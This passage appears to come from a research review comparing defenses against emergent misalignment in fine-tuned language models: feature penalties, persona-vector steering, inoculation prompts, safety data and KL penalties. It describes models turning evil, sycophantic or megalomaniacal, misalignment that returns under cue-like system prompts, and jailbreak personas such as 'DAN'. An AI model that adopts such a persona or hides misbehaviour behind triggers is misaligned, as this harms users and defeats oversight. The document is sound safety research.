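Here z is a feature's current activation and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The first sum covers features that rise with misalignment and the second covers those that fall. A harmful feature that starts at 1 adds 4 to the first sum if training raises it to 3, and nothing if it drops to 0.5. Projection removes a direction completely, whereas this penalty lets each feature stay at its original level.

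Without the penalty, 40% of all answers to a separate set of 29 test prompts were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% at λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% of all answers while incoherence stayed near its undefended level.

The same 20 features, found with financial advice alone, reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six training domains. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. Preserving that performance is a demanding test, because the narrow task was itself to give bad advice or write vulnerable code.

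### What BLOCK-EM's controls rule out

In BLOCK-EM, penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. This control is probably as weak as removing a random direction, because the penalty is zero for any feature that training doesn't move. In the autoencoders that Vetter and colleagues used, only 7 to 27% of features changed their average activation after fine-tuning. If BLOCK-EM's autoencoder is similar, training would have moved only about one to five of its 20 random features, so the penalty would have had little effect.

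In the other, much better control, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the 20 features that changed most during training, without using steering tests to select them. This only partly reduced misalignment and worked substantially worse than penalising the features selected with those tests. So a large change is not enough to identify the right features, and testing what features do provides additional useful information. This result is the strongest evidence in this section against the sceptical view that any heavily used directions would work.

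This result is limited evidence about principal components, because the untested features still reduced misalignment somewhat and a defender could penalise more than 20 of them. The number of features matters. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied it from one to 20, misalignment fell sharply at around 13. The three features added just before that point had little effect on their own, so the drop came from the features together covering enough of the mechanism.

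Another 15 feature sets varied which models were compared and how the candidates were ranked. With set size taken into account, no choice of models or ranking rule was clearly better. Choosing the features therefore seems to require some test of behaviour, but not a specific one. Randomly swapping which features the penalty should hold down and which it should hold up also weakened the defense, so the direction of change matters as well as the choice of features.

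These experiments support selecting features by their effects. This counts as interpretive selection as defined earlier, since it examines what each candidate does, but it doesn't require knowing what a feature means. Someone could run the same search over any set of adjustable parts in a machine they didn't understand. A proponent can fairly reply that the autoencoder supplied features worth testing, and that searching random directions would have been hopeless.

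### Misalignment returns with longer training

With more passes through the data, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. After two passes at λ = 3,000, about 32% of all answers were misaligned. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the model had become misaligned again without using the blocked features.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for why misalignment returned. The features might have changed their meaning during training, but this is less likely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well. The later layers might have learned to produce the behaviour on their own, but misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen. The remaining explanation is that the model learned to use other directions at layer 20 or earlier.

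Two further tests support this. When the researchers replaced the layer-20 activation of each generated token with the original model's activation, misalignment fell to zero with no incoherent answers, so the signal for misalignment was already present at that layer. They also repeated the feature search on the model that had become misaligned again and found 20 new features, which were on average about 60% as effective as the first 20 at causing and repairing misalignment. Blocking 100 features drawn from both searches kept misalignment lower throughout longer training.

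This resembles what happened when Grant and colleagues deleted the training gradient along their evil vector and the model became evil anyway. In both cases, training could still produce the unwanted behaviour in other ways. A defender who relies on a fixed list of features, however carefully chosen, would have to keep checking the model's behaviour during training and perhaps repeat the search.

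### Reading features before testing them

Vetter and colleagues chose features by reading short descriptions of them, and compared these with features that nobody had read. In each of four open-weight models, they took the 200 features per training domain that had risen most in the misaligned model relative to its well-trained counterpart. From these, they picked 25 to 39 per model that seemed to concern jailbreaks, manipulation, mockery or similar themes. They then added each chosen feature to a well-behaved model and measured the highest share of all answers that were misaligned while no more than 10% were incoherent.

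For three of the models, they repeated this with 50 random features from the same group of strongly raised ones.

| Model | Features chosen by reading | Random features from the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The gap averaged 3.27 percentage points (p < 0.001). Because both groups had passed the same test for change, this is the cleanest evidence in these studies that knowing what a feature responds to helps find the features that matter. How much a feature rose did not predict its effect.

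But reading was an inefficient filter, since only 25 of the 126 chosen features (20%) could make a model misaligned. With a few hundred candidates, a defender could skip the reading and test them all, as BLOCK-EM does with 500. Reading would still save computing time, and it may catch a feature whose effect on the test prompts is misleading. The experiment measured how well features cause misalignment in a finished model, which doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones to block during training. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that caused the most misalignment did not consistently realign the misaligned models.

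The strongest single feature in Gemma 3 27B is most active on attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Adding it made 62% of all answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Other successful features produced different behaviour, including megalomania, rigid rules about gender and calls for collective mobilisation. The misaligned character evidently varies, so a vector built from prompts for "evil" might fit some versions better than others.

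### Tracing the features to documents

Features can also help identify which texts a persona resembles. Vetter and colleagues ran one million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that cause misalignment. The top documents often described villains, domination or coercion, though features for sarcasm activated on many unrelated subjects. The documents come from an open collection that stands in for the models' training data, which is not public. The ranking therefore shows what kind of text could have formed a feature, but not whether a particular text did.

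To test the ranking, researchers fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its features. The feature's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases, but the human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. Even after a language model cleaned up the documents and turned them into questions and answers, the highest misalignment rate was 4.58% of all answers, with 32% of answers incoherent.

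When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the documents, training on the pairs produced misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, with 5% of answers incoherent. This highest rate occurred in Gemma 2, using documents selected by a Gemma 3 feature. In Gemma 3 itself, pairs inspired by the same feature's documents made 10.4% of answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for pairs inspired by random documents and trained in the same way. Both the selected content and the form in which the model receives it therefore add to the effect. A developer who screened training data only for villainous themes would flag many human-written texts that do little harm by this measure.

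This use of interpretability goes beyond defending a single training run. Researchers could also rank documents by projecting their activations onto a labelled vector, and comparing the two rankings would show how much the separate features add.

### Once the persona is known, is a label enough?

One argument for interpretability is that the field's real contribution was discovering the persona, even though the labelled recipe is mechanical. Before anyone can write a prompt for an evil assistant and average its activations, they have to suspect that bad medical advice strengthens such a character. On this view, researchers including Wang and colleagues did the hard part, and later defenders can use their discovery without repeating the search.

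It is hard to say whether the discovery required looking inside a model, because the misaligned answers already sounded like a stock villain. Wang and colleagues also trained versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, by rewarding bad answers. The reasoning of some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona", or "AntiGPT" and "DAN", characters that users invoke to get around an assistant's rules. An attentive reader could have guessed from this that a character was involved and built a vector for it.

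The guess would still have needed a test, because what a model writes about itself may not be what drives its behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature provided that test, but adding an ordinary labelled vector could have done so too. The case that interpretability was needed is stronger for two other findings. The toxic persona feature sometimes revealed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before sampled answers did, and the fall in assistant features would have been difficult to guess from villainous answers alone.

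Some experiments support the second half of the argument, that a labelled vector is enough once the persona is known. Nadaf and Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment by removing labelled directions during training, without searching through features.

BLOCK-EM is the main evidence on the other side. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared it with preventative steering across six domains and found that BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more for the same performance on the narrow task. But preventative steering adds a vector, while BLOCK-EM penalises movement in only one direction along each of 20 features. Any of these differences could explain the result. A fairer comparison would apply BLOCK-EM's penalty to movement along a labelled vector, or along 20 labelled vectors for different bad traits, and leave the rest of the training unchanged. If the labelled version did as well, the search through 131,000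 features would be unnecessary, because a few prompts would be enough to find directions that work equally well.

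## Defenses that never look inside the model

The defenses discussed so far all read or change activations. A developer can also work against emergent misalignment with one sentence in the prompt, a few hundred extra training examples, or a penalty on the model's output probabilities. None of these requires a persona direction, so using one is justified only if it has some advantage over them.

### Five defenses on four harmful datasets

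Kaczér and colleagues compared both kinds of defense on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained with rank-32 LoRA on four datasets of 5,400 examples each: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. They tried five defenses:

- Preventative steering uses the evil vector, here at strength 5.
- Inoculation prompting trains the model under a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour ("You are an evil, malicious assistant") and drops the prompt afterwards.
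- Interleaving mixes harmless conversations into the harmful data, here 5% extra, chosen at random or by a selection rule.
- A KL penalty adds to the training error whenever the model's next-word probabilities move away from the original model's.
- A penalty called LDIFS does the same for activations, at every fifth layer.

The table averages the results over the four datasets. Misalignment is the share of all answers that are misaligned, and its columns show the relative fall compared with no defense. Kaczér and colleagues report the 96.6% and 94.3% averages, and the others follow from their results for each dataset.

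| Defense | Fall in misalignment, 7B | Fall in misalignment, 32B | Narrow bad behaviour kept, 7B | Incoherent answers, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 18.1% |
| Preventative steering | 96.6% | 98.4% | 53% | 4.1% |
| Selected safety data | 94.3% | 86.5% | 102% | 13.4% |
| KL penalty | 91.5% | 92.9% | 49% | 1.3% |
| Random safety data | 87.2% | 81.9% | 99% | 18.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42.4% | 79.6% | 93% | 14.0% |
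| LDIFS | 2.0% | not reported | 101% | 17.8% |

At 7B, steering and selected data were practically tied: the gap was 2.3 points, and each score comes from a single training run, so the scores can't show which is better. Steering did best on code and medical advice, and selected data did best on legal and security advice. At 32B, steering was clearly ahead when the extra data was 5%, but selected data caught up at 50%, reducing emergent misalignment by 98.3%.

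The two penalties make an instructive pair. The KL penalty uses only output probabilities, with no label for any trait, and it removed over nine tenths of the misalignment. LDIFS uses activations and removed almost none. Access to activations was therefore neither necessary for a good result nor enough for one. (LDIFS may have had too little weight. Results hardly changed across the hundredfold range that the experimenters tried, so a much stronger penalty might still work.)

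The comparison has no random-vector arm, so we can't tell how much of the 96.6% depends on the evil direction. Drake and Eberstadt provide a rough estimate from a similar case, full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. Over three seeds, 21.8 to 26.8% of all answers were misaligned without steering and 15.5 to 19.4% with a random vector. The random vector removed between a fifth and a little over a third of the misalignment. If that carried over, most of steering's protection would still come from the evil direction. A random-vector arm on these four datasets would settle the question, and would take four more training runs for each random vector tested.

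### Selecting safety data by a gap in prediction error

The selection rule starts from a pool of harmless questions and answers. Several deliberately misaligned models and one aligned model read each answer, and the experimenters record the average prediction error per token, L. (Perplexity is e raised to this power, so a gap in one is a gap in the other.) The score of an example is

s = (L(misaligned) − L(aligned)) / (L(aligned) + ε)

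where L(misaligned) is an average over the misaligned models. If they have an error of 1.6 on some answer and the aligned model has 1.0, the score is about 0.6. If all of them find the answer equally predictable, the score is zero. The small constant ε keeps very predictable answers from dominating the ranking. Errors of 0.05 and 0.01 would give a score of 4 without it, but only 0.36 with ε = 0.1.

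A high score means an aligned model would readily give the answer and a misaligned model would not. When the training mix includes such answers, a model that becomes broadly misaligned predicts them poorly, so adopting a misaligned persona is no longer an easy way to fit the data.

Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, and training on them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore dropped every answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" among its first ten words. Without this filter, 5% of selected data reduced misalignment at 32B by only 70% on average, less than random data did.

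None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test. For example, the examples that protected against insecure code came from models misaligned by training on medical, legal and security advice. This result is more encouraging than Drake and Eberstadt's removal experiment, where removing a persona direction derived from code did not help a medical model.

The rule also needs labels, because the prediction gap compares two groups of models on the same texts, and somebody has to know which models are misaligned. Steering has the same requirement, since a difference-of-means vector compares two labelled groups of texts inside one model, but selecting data doesn't require activations. Random safety data need no labelled contrast, only a source of conversations that the developer trusts, and at 7B they already achieved most of the effect.

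### What the protection costs

Steering's main drawback is that the model learns less of its narrow task. At 7B, the steered model kept 99% of the insecure coding but only 57% of the bad medical advice, 37% of the bad security advice and 17% of the bad legal advice. At 32B, it kept 82% of the coding and 3 to 8% of each kind of bad advice. This is probably because the evil vector directly suppresses harmful advice, while insecure code looks like ordinary work. With selected data, the model kept at least 95% of the narrow behaviour on every dataset at 7B, and about 90% on average at 32B.

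Weaker steering helps only on some datasets. On medical advice, steering at strength 1.5 cut misaligned answers from 19.8% to 1.5% of all answers and kept 96% of the narrow behaviour. On legal advice, even strength 1 removed two fifths of the narrow behaviour, and 9.5% of answers were still misaligned. On code, 55% of answers were incoherent at strength 1, three times the share without the defense.

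The results differ on harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra exercise in which the signs swap meanings, so that "+" might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the versions with swapped signs, and the steered, inoculated and interleaved models did about as well. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at or below 1%. The penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior, whether good or bad, and here that prevented it from learning the new meanings. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, steering raised accuracy from 40.7 to 48.9% over five runs, for reasons nobody has established. However, steering badly damaged learning when the experimenters switched to reinforcement learning.

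At 7B, 13.4% of answers to general questions were incoherent with selected data, against 4.1% with steering. Undefended models were even less coherent, so the harmful data cause most of the incoherence, but selected data reduce it less than steering does.

### Inoculation prompting and its conflicting results

The usual explanation for inoculation prompting is that the prompt makes the bad answers more likely before the model trains on them. An instruction to be evil, for example, raises the probability of an evil answer, so training on that answer has less effect on how the model behaves without the instruction. Grant and colleagues found that evil prompts do lower the prediction error on evil answers, as this explanation requires. As controls, they also tested random grammatical sentences and prompts for other traits. Neither protected the model, so the content of the prompt matters.

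How well it protects is harder to say, because in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments the same sentence removed 42% of the misalignment in a 7B model and 80% in a 32B model. One possible reason is that the larger model takes on the evil role more fully. Earlier work by Wichers and colleagues, which Grant and colleagues cite, found that prompts protect better when they bring out the trait more strongly.

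Drake and Eberstadt report the best result. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code, but preceded each example with a text that presented the flaws as part of a legitimate security exercise. Misalignment fell from 4.75% of all answers to 0.0%. Projecting out the persona direction in the same study left 1.6%, so the added text worked better than the intervention on activations. Starting from the base model, the text reduced misalignment less, from 4.3% to 1.0%. The share of coherent code in the answers rose from 65% to 87%, but the share of that code with security holes fell from 27.8% to 9.7%, so the model also lost much of the narrow skill of writing insecure code.

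Each of these results comes from one seed, and in Nadaf's experiment on the 14-billion-parameter model, a similar framing did not reduce misalignment.

Training settings may explain part of the disagreement. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five sets of bad advice, using nearly the same one-sentence inoculation prompt as Kaczér and colleagues. On average, 1.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 10 to 18% on advice data in the earlier study. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was a tenth of that in the earlier study. They compared the inoculated models with the original model, not with models fine-tuned without the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the low rate is due to the prompt.

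Longer training can reverse the ranking of steering and inoculation. In one set of runs by Grant and colleagues, with a single pass through the openly evil data, the mean "evil" score out of 100 was 76.4 without a defense, 7.8 with steering and 0.4 with inoculation. (These runs are separate from the one-pass runs described earlier, which had a higher undefended score.) With three passes, inoculation worked less well than steering. It also became less effective as the pool of prompts grew. In models that were already evil, steering reduced the trait but inoculation had no clear effect. Grant and colleagues note that other teams have seen inoculation reduce an existing trait, so this failure may be specific to their set-up.

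### Turning the prompt into a vector

If a prompt works by changing activations, a developer could make the same change without the prompt. Grant and colleagues tried this. They ran 2,340 evil training examples through the original model with and without an inoculation prompt, subtracted the activations at every token after the prompt, and averaged the differences. This gave one vector per layer, which they added to that layer's activations during training at strength 1.

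The model trained with these vectors had an "evil" score of 0.7, compared with 48.9 for the model trained with the prompts themselves under the same conditions. The same hint protected the model far better when it was added to the activations as a constant vector than when it was given as text. One reason may be that a prompt's influence varies from token to token and the model can learn to discount it, while the vectors stay the same. The two interventions also changed the training gradient in quite different ways, so the vectors are not simply a stronger version of the prompt.

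This is the clearest case so far of internal access adding something to a black-box method, but it required very little understanding. Nobody inspected the vectors or chose among them, and the method didn't need a set of helpful answers for contrast because the prompt supplied the label. The experiment also lacked a control with random vectors at every layer, which would disturb the model much more than the single random vector at layer 20 in the earlier experiments. After one pass, the prompt alone had already lowered the score to 0.4, so the vectors may help only in longer training.

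### Misalignment that waits for a cue

All these comparisons use standard questions, and a model can pass them but still misbehave when given the right cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when they asked the same questions with a system prompt requiring the answer to be formatted as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

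Inoculation leaves a similar gap. The inoculation prompt brings the misbehaviour back, but so do innocent prompts of similar form, and even prompts with the opposite meaning. Kwon and colleagues' models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average, but 48.1% of the time when the system prompt again called them a malicious assistant. Dubiński and colleagues found that the problem was smaller, but still present, when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

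This weakens the case for the black-box defenses, especially interleaving, because Kaczér and colleagues did not look for such triggers. But it doesn't show that persona directions are safer. Dubiński and colleagues did not test steering, and Nadaf reports that a model defended through its persona subspace relapsed past his threshold under an inoculation-style prompt, though he tested this at only one strength.

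Activations may help find the triggers. Kwon and colleagues recorded an inoculated model's activation at the last token of each candidate prompt, before it answered, and computed its cosine similarity to the average activation on the model's training examples. The closer the two were, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at 7B and 0.77 at 14B. Similarity between the texts of the prompts gave weaker correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In a parallel experiment on writing in capital letters, activation similarity gave correlations of at least 0.90, while text similarity gave a slightly negative one.

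A developer can get the same information without internal access by running every prompt and counting the bad answers. Computing the cosine doesn't require generating or judging answers, so a developer could use it to screen thousands of prompts with little compute, then run the full test only on the most suspicious ones. This requires activations from a finished model and a reference set, but nobody has to interpret the activations.

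### What a black-box success can prove

If a black-box defense matches steering, nobody needs internal access to get that result, but steering itself may still depend on understanding the model. Selected data would have reduced misalignment by 94.3% whether the evil vector worked because researchers had correctly identified a persona or because any labelled average would have worked. Only experiments that change the vector and keep the rest of the training fixed can distinguish those two possibilities.

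The first conclusion also applies only to the results that the two methods share. At 7B, on standard questions, selected data and steering prevent broad misalignment equally well. They differ in coherence and in how much of the narrow task they preserve, and nobody has compared them under triggers. For a provider who fine-tunes models on customers' data and wants the customers' tasks to succeed, selected data look like the better choice. For repairing a model that is already evil, Grant and colleagues' results favour steering over a prompt, though they did not try selected data.

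Combining the two approaches would test more directly what the persona direction adds. An experimenter could rank the same pool of harmless conversations twice, once by the prediction gap and once by how far each answer's activations lie from the evil end of the persona direction. Training with the top 5% of each list would keep the defense the same except for the ranking method. If the two lists protected equally well, the persona direction would add nothing to the choice of data. A third list, ranked along a random direction, would show whether the ranking mattered at all.

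## Where the recipe fails, and whether understanding predicts it

A defender can compute a persona vector correctly and still make a model worse with it. The labels identify the trait, but they don't show whether to add or subtract the vector, which kinds of training it can be used in without harming the model, or whether adding it strengthens the trait at all. The best argument that these defenses need interpretability is that only someone who understands the model could answer such questions in advance. That argument works only if understanding the model answers them better than trying the defense and looking at the result.

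### Subtracting the persona direction during training

Misalignment doubled when Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model away from a bad persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They used three training seeds and collected 800 answers per run.

| Intervention during training | Misaligned share of all answers | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 21.8–26.8% |
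| Persona direction subtracted, strength 2 | 37.8% | one seed only |
| Persona direction subtracted, strength 4 | 49.7% | 48.0–51.2% |
| Random vector of equal length | not reported | 15.5–19.4% |

The rate rose by 23 to 27 percentage points in every seed. Three random vectors are too few for a rank test to reach significance, but their results differ by only about four points, and the gap between them and the persona direction is about 30 points.

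Drake and Eberstadt explain the result as compensation. Training on the data rewards misaligned activations, and the subtraction removes some of that misalignment, so training builds more of it into the weights. The earlier two-number example for preventative steering gives the same answer, because fitting the data requires a total of 3 along the trait axis and training adjusts the model's own value until the total is right.

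| Done along the trait axis during training | Value the model learns |
|---|---|
| Add 5 | −2 |
| Nothing | 3 |
| Subtract 5 | 8 |
| Project the axis out | 0 |

Subtraction is therefore preventative steering with the wrong sign. When Kaczér and colleagues used the opposite sign, misalignment fell from 19.75% to 0.17% of all answers. They used a model of the same size, LoRA, and a different dataset of bad medical advice.

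The last row of the table matters because Drake and Eberstadt conclude from the inversion that removing the direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. Their experiment subtracted a fixed amount, which training can offset. Projection removes the entire component along the direction, so increasing that component has no effect, and Nadaf's projection eliminated misalignment from bad advice. The inversion is a good reason not to subtract during training but weak evidence against projection.

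The same reasoning suggests another reading of one of their null results. They also steered towards the persona while the 7-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, and it became no more misaligned than with a random vector. They infer that a direction which produces misalignment in a finished model can't install it through training. But adding the vector during training is the defense, so counter-pressure would lead us to expect no misalignment there. (This arm used one seed, and insecure code hardly misaligns the model at that size anyway.)

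The random vectors seem to have lowered the rate too, from 24.0% to 15.5% in the one seed with both figures available, a drop of about four standard errors. Compensation doesn't explain this, because a random vector leaves the trait value unchanged in the two-number example. Perhaps any constant disturbance makes the advice harder to learn, or perhaps it makes more answers incoherent, which lowers the rate because the rate is calculated over all answers. Measuring how much bad medical advice these models still gave would help decide between the two explanations.

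Avoiding the inversion did not require understanding the model. The counter-pressure account predicts the correct sign, and a defender who knew it would not have subtracted the direction. But a defender who tried both signs once would have learned the same rule. Drake and Eberstadt found the effect by running the experiment, and said they knew of no earlier report of it.

### Preventative steering under reinforcement learning

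Even with the right sign, the evil vector can stop a model from learning a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 school arithmetic problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from scores. A judge model rewarded correct results and the required format. The table gives accuracy on 100 held-out problems, averaged over three seeds. (The text of the paper gives the size of the test set as 1,319.)

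| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.33% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.66% |
| With the evil vector, strength 1 | 66.00% |
| With the evil vector, strength 5 | 38.33% |
| With an "evil" system prompt | 91.00% |
| With a weak KL penalty | 87.66% |
| With 5% safety data | 91.30% |

At strength 1 the model learned nothing measurable, and at strength 5 it ended up far worse than before training. The steered results vary a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of about ten points. Kaczér and colleagues also tested the checkpoint with the highest training reward, so the 66.00% may come from models that had barely trained.

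The same kind of vector did no harm when the model learned altered arithmetic from worked examples, possibly because the data in ordinary fine-tuning supply the right next token however badly the steered model would have done by itself. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers. It writes four answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If the four score 9, 2, 2 and 2, the average is 3.75, so training reinforces the first answer. If the vector spoils all four and each scores 2, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

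This explanation concerns disturbance in general, not evil in particular. It fits the result for the "evil" prompt, which did no damage although it asked for the same character, and Grant and colleagues' finding that evil and random vectors of equal length raise a model's prediction error by nearly the same amount. A random vector might therefore ruin the training just as badly.

The experiment had no random-vector arm, so it cannot show whether the collapse was specific to the evil direction. If random vectors caused the same collapse, the problem would be adding any constant vector while a model generates its own training data, and knowledge of the persona would not help. If accuracy stayed near 90% with random vectors, something particular to the evil direction would be interfering with reward learning, and that would need explaining. Testing random vectors with three seeds at two strengths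 would take six more runs of a small model.

In either case, detecting the failure requires no theory. Kaczér and colleagues report that the reward collapsed during training, which anyone watching the reward curve would have noticed.

### The slope of the training error

Theory would be more valuable if it could identify dangerous cases before anyone trained a model. Drake and Eberstadt propose two routes to misalignment. The first is the shortcut described earlier, which low-rank LoRA takes when the narrow task is far from the bad character in the model's internal representation, as insecure code seems to be. The second occurs when the task is close to the character, as bad medical advice seems to be, so learning it makes the model broadly misaligned under any training method.

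In the second case, the persona is only part of what training changes. Researchers took the weight changes from full fine-tuning on bad medical advice and kept only the largest components. Misalignment rose steadily as they kept more components, up to 256, so no small set of directions accounted for the misalignment.

The theory depends on a distance that nobody can yet measure well. Drake and Eberstadt concede that their direct geometric measure barely separates medical advice from code, so they use the slope of the training error along the persona direction as a stand-in. This slope is the same summed pressure that Grant and colleagues examine, except that they use cosines, which rescale it.

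A slope of −0.5 means that a push of 0.01 towards the persona lowers the error by about 0.005. A slope near zero means that a small push barely changes how well the model fits its data.

They measured the slope in four versions of Qwen2.5-32B, each fully fine-tuned on a different dataset, and compared it with the misalignment rate. They also had the training answers rated for how openly harmful they were.

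| Training set | Rated openness of harm | Size of slope | Misaligned share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky finance | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The slopes put all four datasets in the right order, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time (one of 24 possible orders). The ratings get the order wrong, since the most openly harmful dataset comes third for misalignment.

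The 1-in-24 odds of getting this order by chance overstate the evidence, because telling code from advice is easy, and chance would order the three advice sets correctly one time in six. The ratings also order those three sets perfectly in reverse, with the least openly harmful advice causing the most misalignment. Three points can easily line up like this by chance, so the pattern is too weak to support a theory.

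A bigger problem is that the slopes come from models that had already finished training. By then, a developer can ask the model the standard eight questions and count the bad answers, so the slope comes too late to be a forecast. It is also unclear why the slope should be large in a model that has learned the persona. In the two-number example, the slope along the trait axis is −3 before training and zero once the model has reached 3. A slope near zero after training could therefore mean either that the data never pushed the model toward the persona or that the model has fully learned it.

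A slope measured before training would be a real forecast, but the evidence that it predicts misalignment is less encouraging. In the original instruction-tuned model, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code and −0.37 on secure code, and roughly zero for a random direction. Secure code therefore has about 70% of insecure code's slope, even though it doesn't cause misalignment. Training on insecure code also misaligned this model with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. The starting slope can't predict that difference, because both methods start from the same model and data.

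The probe does worst in the model where the defense backfired. After full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, the slope was only 0.013, although about 24% of answers were misaligned. A defender who trusted the probe would have concluded that the persona direction hardly mattered, but subtracting it during the same kind of training doubled misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt rightly warn that slopes from models of different sizes are not on the same scale, and suggest that medical advice misaligns the smaller model without the shortcut. They call the screen tentative, and each of its points comes from one seed.

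Drake and Eberstadt's theory makes one prediction that they did not test, that bad medical advice also misaligns the 32-billion-parameter model under LoRA. Kaczér and colleagues' results confirm it. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on Chua and colleagues' medical dataset with rank-32 LoRA, 35.4% of all its answers were misaligned. But almost any account of emergent misalignment would have predicted that, and the theory is too flexible to make more surprising predictions. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by full fine-tuning on insecure code, though the same combination left Qwen2.5-32B almost unharmed. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that code may lie closer to the bad character in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B, but they can't check this. They accept that a developer with a new model cannot know in advance which combinations are safe.

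### Predicting which vector protects against which trait

Grant and colleagues offer a diagnostic to run before training. They put a candidate vector into the model, compute the gradient on the training data, and check whether the push towards the unwanted trait has reversed. As before, the cosine is positive when training pushes towards the trait and negative when it pushes away.

This was tried with vectors for evil and sycophancy. At strength 5, the evil vector produced cosines below −0.035 with both trait directions at layer 20. The sycophancy vector produced a cosine of almost −0.04 with its own direction, but its cosine with the evil direction stayed positive. The evil vector should therefore protect against both traits, and the sycophancy vector only against sycophancy.

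Full training runs agreed with this. The table gives the judge's mean score for the trait in the training data, out of 100.

| Training data | Vector added | Predicted to protect | Trait score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | None | – | 90.8 |
| Evil | Evil | Yes | 42.6 |
| Evil | Sycophancy | No | 81.2 |
| Sycophantic | Sycophancy | Yes | 50.0 |
| Sycophantic | Evil, strength 5 | Yes | 57.8 |

An undefended model scored 94.1 for sycophancy in the runs described earlier, so the evil vector protected against sycophancy nearly as well as the sycophancy vector did. This asymmetry is hard to guess from the names of the traits.

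Still, this is a small test. Anyone would expect a vector to work against its own trait, so only two of the four predictions were informative, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Grant and colleagues also use the sycophancy vector's failure against evil as a control earlier in the paper, and they don't say they made the predictions before seeing the outcomes.

The cosine also shows the direction of a vector's effect but not its size. The evil vector reversed the push on all three of the other models tested with evil data, yet the trained models still scored between 42 and 63. A defender who saw the reversal might have expected much better protection. A harder test for a diagnostic would be the hallucination vector on Qwen3-4B, which came from the standard recipe and barely worked. Flagging that vector before training would keep a defender from relying on it.

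Training changes activations only through the weights, so the activations need not follow the gradient, which leaves another gap in the theory. Grant and colleagues checked the link by taking a single training step and measuring how the activations moved. They tended to move in the direction that lowers the error, and adding the evil vector during the step reduced the movement towards evil at layers 16, 20 and 24. But the match was far from exact, and movement towards evil was visible only in the later layers. Given this and the finding that deleting the gradient along the evil vector leaves the model just as evil, the cosine is a useful indicator but does not measure what protects the model.

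### Would a short trial run predict as well?

Instead of using either diagnostic, a defender could fine-tune on a fraction of the data with the defense in place, ask the model some test questions, and extrapolate to the full dataset. Neither study compares its diagnostic with this approach.

Some results suggest that a short trial run would predict the outcome well. When Drake and Eberstadt saved the model repeatedly during full fine-tuning on insecure code, 0.75% of all answers were misaligned after 11 of more than 410 steps, and the rate never rose above that. A trial covering the first 3% of training would therefore have forecast the outcome correctly. The reinforcement-learning failure should also show up quickly, since the reward collapses.

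Other results show that a short trial can mislead. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, inoculation prompting looked better than preventative steering after one pass through openly evil data but worse after three. BLOCK-EM, the defense that penalises 20 chosen features, suppressed misalignment at first but became less effective with further training. A short trial measures the outcome directly and needs no theory, but it gives little evidence of whether the protection lasts.

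The diagnostics are not clearly better on that point. Grant and colleagues' cosines changed a great deal during training, and a single measurement beforehand would not capture this. Computing a cosine is faster than a training run, because it takes a few hundred examples and no training. The time saved is small in these experiments, since complete runs are short. It could be considerable for a large model with dozens of candidate vectors, where it would be sensible to screen with cosines and then run trials on the best few.

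Testing which method predicts better would take perhaps twenty combinations of vector, trait and dataset, including some that fail. For each combination, experimenters would record the cosine, the result of a trial on a tenth of the data, and the result of full training. They would then check whether the cosine or the trial ranks the full-training results more accurately. If the trial ranked them better, the only remaining argument for understanding as a forecasting tool would be that the cosine takes less computation.

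### Vectors that detect a trait and steer the other way

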